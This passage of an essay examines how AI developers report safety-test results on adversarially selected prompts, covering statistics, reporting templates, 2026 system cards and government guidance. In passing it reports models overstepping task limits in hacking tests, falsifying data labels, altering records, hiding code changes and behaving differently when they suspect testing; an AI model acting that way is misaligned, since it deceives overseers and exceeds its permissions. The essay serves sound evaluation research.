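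Held-back items can't reveal weaknesses that the original search missed. To find those, the evaluator has to run a new search on the new version. In summer 2026, after substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic published a follow-up in which agents in new simulated workplaces altered records, hid a code change and mislabelled a transcript. A new search doesn't show how much safer the model has become unless someone also runs it on the old version.

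How long the held-back half stays useful depends more on how people use it than on its age. Each score reveals a little about the prompts in it, and a developer who gets a bad score will want to see the prompts responsible. Once the developer trains on those prompts, they count as old items, and the evaluator has to replace them.

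## How should results on the hardest items be reported?

Suppose a company announces that "version 2 is 85% safer than version 1 on our hardest prompts". An attacking program made 50,000 attempts against version 1 and kept 300 prompts that version 1 failed. Version 2 failed 45 of the same 300, so the failure rate did fall by 85%, from 100% to 15%.

An honest version would be longer:

> We reran version 1 on 300 prompts that an automated search had found by attacking it, and it failed 126 (42%, 95% interval 34–50%). Version 2 failed 45 of the same prompts (15%, 9–21%). In a random sample of 10,000 prompts from ordinary use, version 1 failed 60 (0.60%, 0.46–0.77%) and version 2 failed 36 (0.36%, 0.25–0.50%).

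The reduction is 85% in the announcement, 64% when version 1 is run again, and 40% in ordinary use. The last two figures may differ because the search targeted version 1's weaknesses, or because version 2 has new weaknesses that the search did not cover. Readers need both the hard-set and ordinary-use figures, because the random sample of ordinary use contains few determined attacks.

### What a reader needs to know

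To weigh a result on a selected set, a reader needs:

- the source of the candidate prompts, such as real traffic, hired writers or an attacking program
- the selector, and whether any tested model is the selector itself or a close relative of it
- the rule for keeping an item, for example one failure in four tries
- whether the evaluator scored new responses or the ones used for selection
- the search budget
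- the judge, and how often it errs on each tested model
- the number of failures and of trials, and whether a trial is a prompt, a response or a whole search
- an interval that allows for similar items
- the claim that the result is meant to support, whether about faults, rankings or risk in use

The short statement above covers only part of this, and the company could put the rest in a table. If the company omits the fourth item, readers may mistake regression to the mean for an improvement.

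Kaur proposes a more demanding template for tests that find no failures. It has 22 fields, which the developer fills in for each harm category and each model. Besides the counts, the developer reports how often the test flags a model known to be unsafe and how often it would flag an acceptable one. The developer also reports how the model does on types of attack held back from the main test, and the strongest claim the sample size supports. In the last field, the developer states whether the harm may be too rare for any feasible test to rule out. If so, the developer should say what other evidence it relies on.

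Kaur thinks developers already have the data they need. That seems optimistic for the two catch rates, which require separate runs on reference models. The template also lacks fields for the judge's error rates and the model used to select the items, both of which it needs for a selected set. She also wants developers to publish their harm categories, sampling plan and decision criteria before testing, which would stop them from choosing the most flattering comparison afterwards.

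### One rate with exact counts in nine documents

Kaur's preliminary review covered nine public documents that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta released with their models between 2023 and 2025. The documents gave an exact numerator and denominator for only one harm rate. None gave the information needed to account for similarity among items.

Without the counts, a rate of 2% could mean one failure in 50 trials or 200 in 10,000. The 95% interval is 0.05% to 10.6% in the first case and 1.7% to 2.3% in the second.

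Even exact counts can mislead if the unit is unclear. Anthropic tested Claude 2 on 328 held-out prompts and reported four cases in which a response was rated more harmful than a standard refusal. That is 1.2% of prompts, with a confidence interval of 0.33% to 3.09%. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total, and didn't report how many of those were harmful. If one harmful response was enough for a prompt to be counted, between 4 and 20 responses were harmful, which is 0.24% to 1.2% of all responses.

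Kaur argues that a claim about deployment concerns responses, because those are what users receive. An attacker who can retry a prompt cares more about the share of prompts that work at least once. Anthropic could have served readers interested in either measure by publishing both counts.

### Correcting for similar items

Anthropic also noted that in one of the four Claude 2 cases, about half of the sampled responses went wrong. Responses to the same prompt tend to succeed or fail together, as rewordings of one attack do. Survey statisticians correct for this by calculating an effective sample size:

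effective sample size = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

Here n is the number of trials, m is the average number of trials in each group of similar trials, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group. All n trials count in full if ρ is 0, while each group counts as a single trial if ρ is 1.

Suppose the 300 prompts in the opening example are 60 attacks with five wordings each, and ρ is 0.25. The denominator is then 2, so the 300 prompts give as much information as 150 independent ones. The margin of error around version 2's 15% grows from about 4 percentage points to about 6, which is the margin used in the honest statement.

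The formula is an approximation, and the effective sample size usually isn't a whole number. Kaur therefore recommends publishing both the exact interval from the raw counts and an interval from a statistical model that represents the groups directly. Evaluators can also resample whole groups, as in Humanity's First Exam.

### Two system cards from September 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic published system cards for GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 two days apart. Both contain some exact counts, which were rare in the documents Kaur reviewed.

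OpenAI warns repeatedly that its test sets selected for difficulty, including the Production Benchmarks, don't show how often failures happen in ordinary use. It also gives 95% intervals for the fixed set of jailbreaks described earlier. Half of those prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data, so separate scores for the two halves would show whether Astra had mainly learned to resist familiar attacks. For attackers that adapt over several turns, OpenAI reports how the results change with the number of attempts. It doesn't say how long the search for the fixed prompts lasted, or how often the judge made mistakes.

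OpenAI also comes close to pairing a hard set with ordinary use. In the hacking test described earlier, Astra never attacked the planted target, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol did in more than half of its attempts. The company then had both models continue 54,218 past coding tasks from its own staff, with simulated tools. Its automatic monitor flagged serious misbehaviour 34 times for Astra (0.063%) and 73 times for Sol (0.135%). The hacking test alone would not have shown that Astra still overstepped its limits on the staff tasks, about half as often as Sol.

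OpenAI published the counts, so readers can calculate the intervals, which are roughly 0.04% to 0.09% for Astra and 0.11% to 0.17% for Sol. A monitor assigned the flags, so some could be false alarms. OpenAI also cautions that its staff's coding tasks differ from public use. Astra showed signs of suspecting a test in 9.6% of these tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags than Sol.

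In a test of realistic workplace software, Astra took destructive actions in 0.0% of cases and Sol in 2.9%, but OpenAI doesn't give the number of cases. No failures in 100 cases would still allow a true failure rate of up to 3%, while none in 10,000 would allow at most 0.03%.

Anthropic's main test of harmful requests, which covers 16 policy areas in seven languages, has the same problem. Anthropic reports a margin of error for each model but not the number of prompts. Fable 5.1 gave harmless responses 94.67% of the time (± 0.73 points), compared with 97.09% (± 0.20) for the earlier Mythos 5. If these are ordinary 95% margins, they imply about 3,600 responses from Fable 5.1 and 27,000 from Mythos 5. Anthropic doesn't explain why the margins differ so much, and readers can't tell whether Fable 5.1 answered fewer prompts.

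Anthropic's election test includes 300 harmful requests. Mythos 5.1, which is Fable 5.1 with looser safeguards, apparently failed one of them. Anthropic reports this as 99.67% ± 0.66%, a range that extends above 100%. The exact interval is 98.2% to 99.99%. Anthropic reports 100% with no margin of error for earlier models that passed every request, although passing all 300 is compatible with a failure rate of up to 1%.

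A test of malicious coding requests shows why the clustering correction matters. Anthropic ran 61 prompts ten times each. Mythos 5.1 refused 90.3% of the time and Claude Opus 5 refused 83.6%, but Anthropic gives no margins of error. If all 610 runs were independent, the margin around 90.3% would be 2.3 points. If the correlation between runs of the same prompt is 0.5, the 610 runs provide only as much information as about 111 independent runs, and the margin is 5.5 points. The gap between the two models could then be due to chance. A prompt-by-prompt comparison would be more precise, but only Anthropic has the data for it.

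Anthropic handles selection most carefully when reporting results on a benchmark from Gray Swan, a company that runs public red-teaming competitions. Gray Swan chose 1,804 prompt-injection attacks that had worked on many models. Anthropic reports results only for models that were not targets in those competitions, because competitors tailor their attacks to the models they target. Fable 5.1 may still share weaknesses with older Claude models that were targets.

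OpenAI used a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks. Given 15 attempts, attackers succeeded 8.5% of the time against Astra and 1.0% of the time against Fable 5.1. These figures aren't a sound basis for ranking the models because they don't clearly meet the conditions for comparing attack success rates. OpenAI doesn't say whether its models were targets in the competitions, and the two companies had different safeguards switched on. Some requests to Fable 5.1 triggered a safeguard that had an older model, Opus 4.8, answer instead.

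Anthropic also reports how much searching its outside testers did. Trajectory Labs worked for about 74 hours and sent more than 6,500 requests without getting a complete working exploit from Fable 5.1 alone, though in four sessions it got one with help from a weaker model. Anthropic doesn't report how often the same testers succeed against a model known to be vulnerable, so it is hard to tell how much their failure proves.

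### What official guidance covers

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, its voluntary guidance on testing language models, in January 2026 and took comments until the end of March. One of the draft's three main parts covers analysing and reporting results. The draft applies only to automated benchmarks, and NIST expects to write further guidelines for other kinds of evaluation.

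A second publication, NIST's *New Report*, followed in February. It says that common ways of reporting benchmark results may rest on unstated assumptions, confuse different meanings of performance, or misjudge uncertainty. It recommends statistical models that estimate each item's difficulty along with each AI model's accuracy, much as item response theory does. NIST tried these statistical models on 22 leading AI models and three benchmarks.

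These methods can estimate how a model would do on a wider population of items like the ones tested. For a selected set, that population consists of the items the search tends to find, rather than the items that come up in ordinary use.

The Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, an international group of government AI bodies, issued a guide to automated evaluations in July. But the guide (NAAIMES, 2026) excludes red-team testing and the interpretation of results, the two subjects that matter most for hard test sets.

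*What information should AI evaluators share?* has more relevant advice. This blog post, published by Canada's industry ministry (ISED) in a series by the network's members, recommends that evaluators state the purpose of a test, the method, the exact model and settings, and the limits of the result. It also recommends that people spot-check automated judges and that almost every result come with a confidence interval. For example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. Its recommendation that evaluators disclose their relationship with the developer would be a sensible tenth item for the list above. The post doesn't discuss how choosing items for their difficulty changes a score.

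### Should evaluators publish the hard items?

Attackers can copy published prompts, and developers can train on them, which spoils the prompts as a test.

Evaluators can publish nearly everything on the reporting list while keeping the prompts private. For example, they can state that a search made 50,000 attempts and found 300 failures. Some details, such as which tactics worked best, are sensitive even without the prompts. ISED suggests three levels of disclosure. The public gets enough to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments get more sensitive information, and developers get the details they need to fix the faults.

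However, keeping test items secret prevents outsiders from finding errors in them. Most of Humanity's Last Exam was public, so researchers were able to discover how many of its answers were wrong. If an evaluator keeps a safety set private, someone independent should check a sample of its items and verdicts. The evaluator could also publish a small random sample of the less dangerous prompts and retire them from the test.

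The usual remedy for training on the test is to keep the test set sealed. Kaur wants independent bodies to maintain sealed sets, and PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* describes a government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen, starting with models that handle both images and text. How much of a test set to withhold is still debated, but ISED warns that it may have to be a large proportion, because developers can use the released part to generate similar training data.

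A sealed set can also leak during use. Unless the evaluator can run the model on its own computers, it has to send the prompts to the developer's servers. A contract can forbid the developer to keep the prompts, but outsiders can't easily check whether the developer complies.

Outside evaluators also reduce the conflict of interest in a company grading its own product. Some of the clearest results in OpenAI's card come from outside evaluators. In simulated hacking challenges run by the UK AI Security Institute, Astra went after targets outside the task in 60 of 499 runs when the instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. Apollo Research, a safety lab, found that Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs of another test, compared with 36 of 100 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

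Apollo added that such low rates were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the model often suspected it was being tested and Apollo had only three days to evaluate it. Outside evaluators depend on the access a developer gives them, but they have more freedom with models whose weights anyone can download, such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, which NIST's AI centre evaluated in April 2026.

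### Who reads the caveats?

Kaur's template would produce 352 entries for a model tested in 16 harm categories. Few people will read them all, and journalists and customers may read none. Companies also tend to drop warnings when they repeat their results elsewhere. In an announcement about Astra, OpenAI said the model refused 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That sentence doesn't include the system card's warning that attackers designed its jailbreak prompts to defeat earlier models. If these are the same tests, that would put Sol at a disadvantage.

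That is a good argument against relying on long caveats, but specialists still need the details. A regulator deciding whether to trust a clean result can't use a summary that omits the search budget. The full table can go in an appendix, as long as readers can understand the headline result without it.

For everyone else, a short standard statement would help. *EvalCards* (2025) argues more broadly for standard reporting, and draws a parallel with chemistry before the Karlsruhe Congress gave chemists common conventions. For a selected set, the statement could include how the evaluator chose the items, the new model's failure count, the old model's failure count on a fresh run, and both models' failure counts in a random sample of ordinary use.

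ISED cautions that rigid reporting rules can encourage gaming, and a standard warning can also become boilerplate. OpenAI uses the same sentence about unrepresentative error rates in two parts of the Astra card, and regular readers will soon skip it. They are less likely to skip a failure rate for ordinary use printed beside the rate on the hardest items. If a developer hasn't measured the rate for ordinary use, it should print "not measured" in its place.
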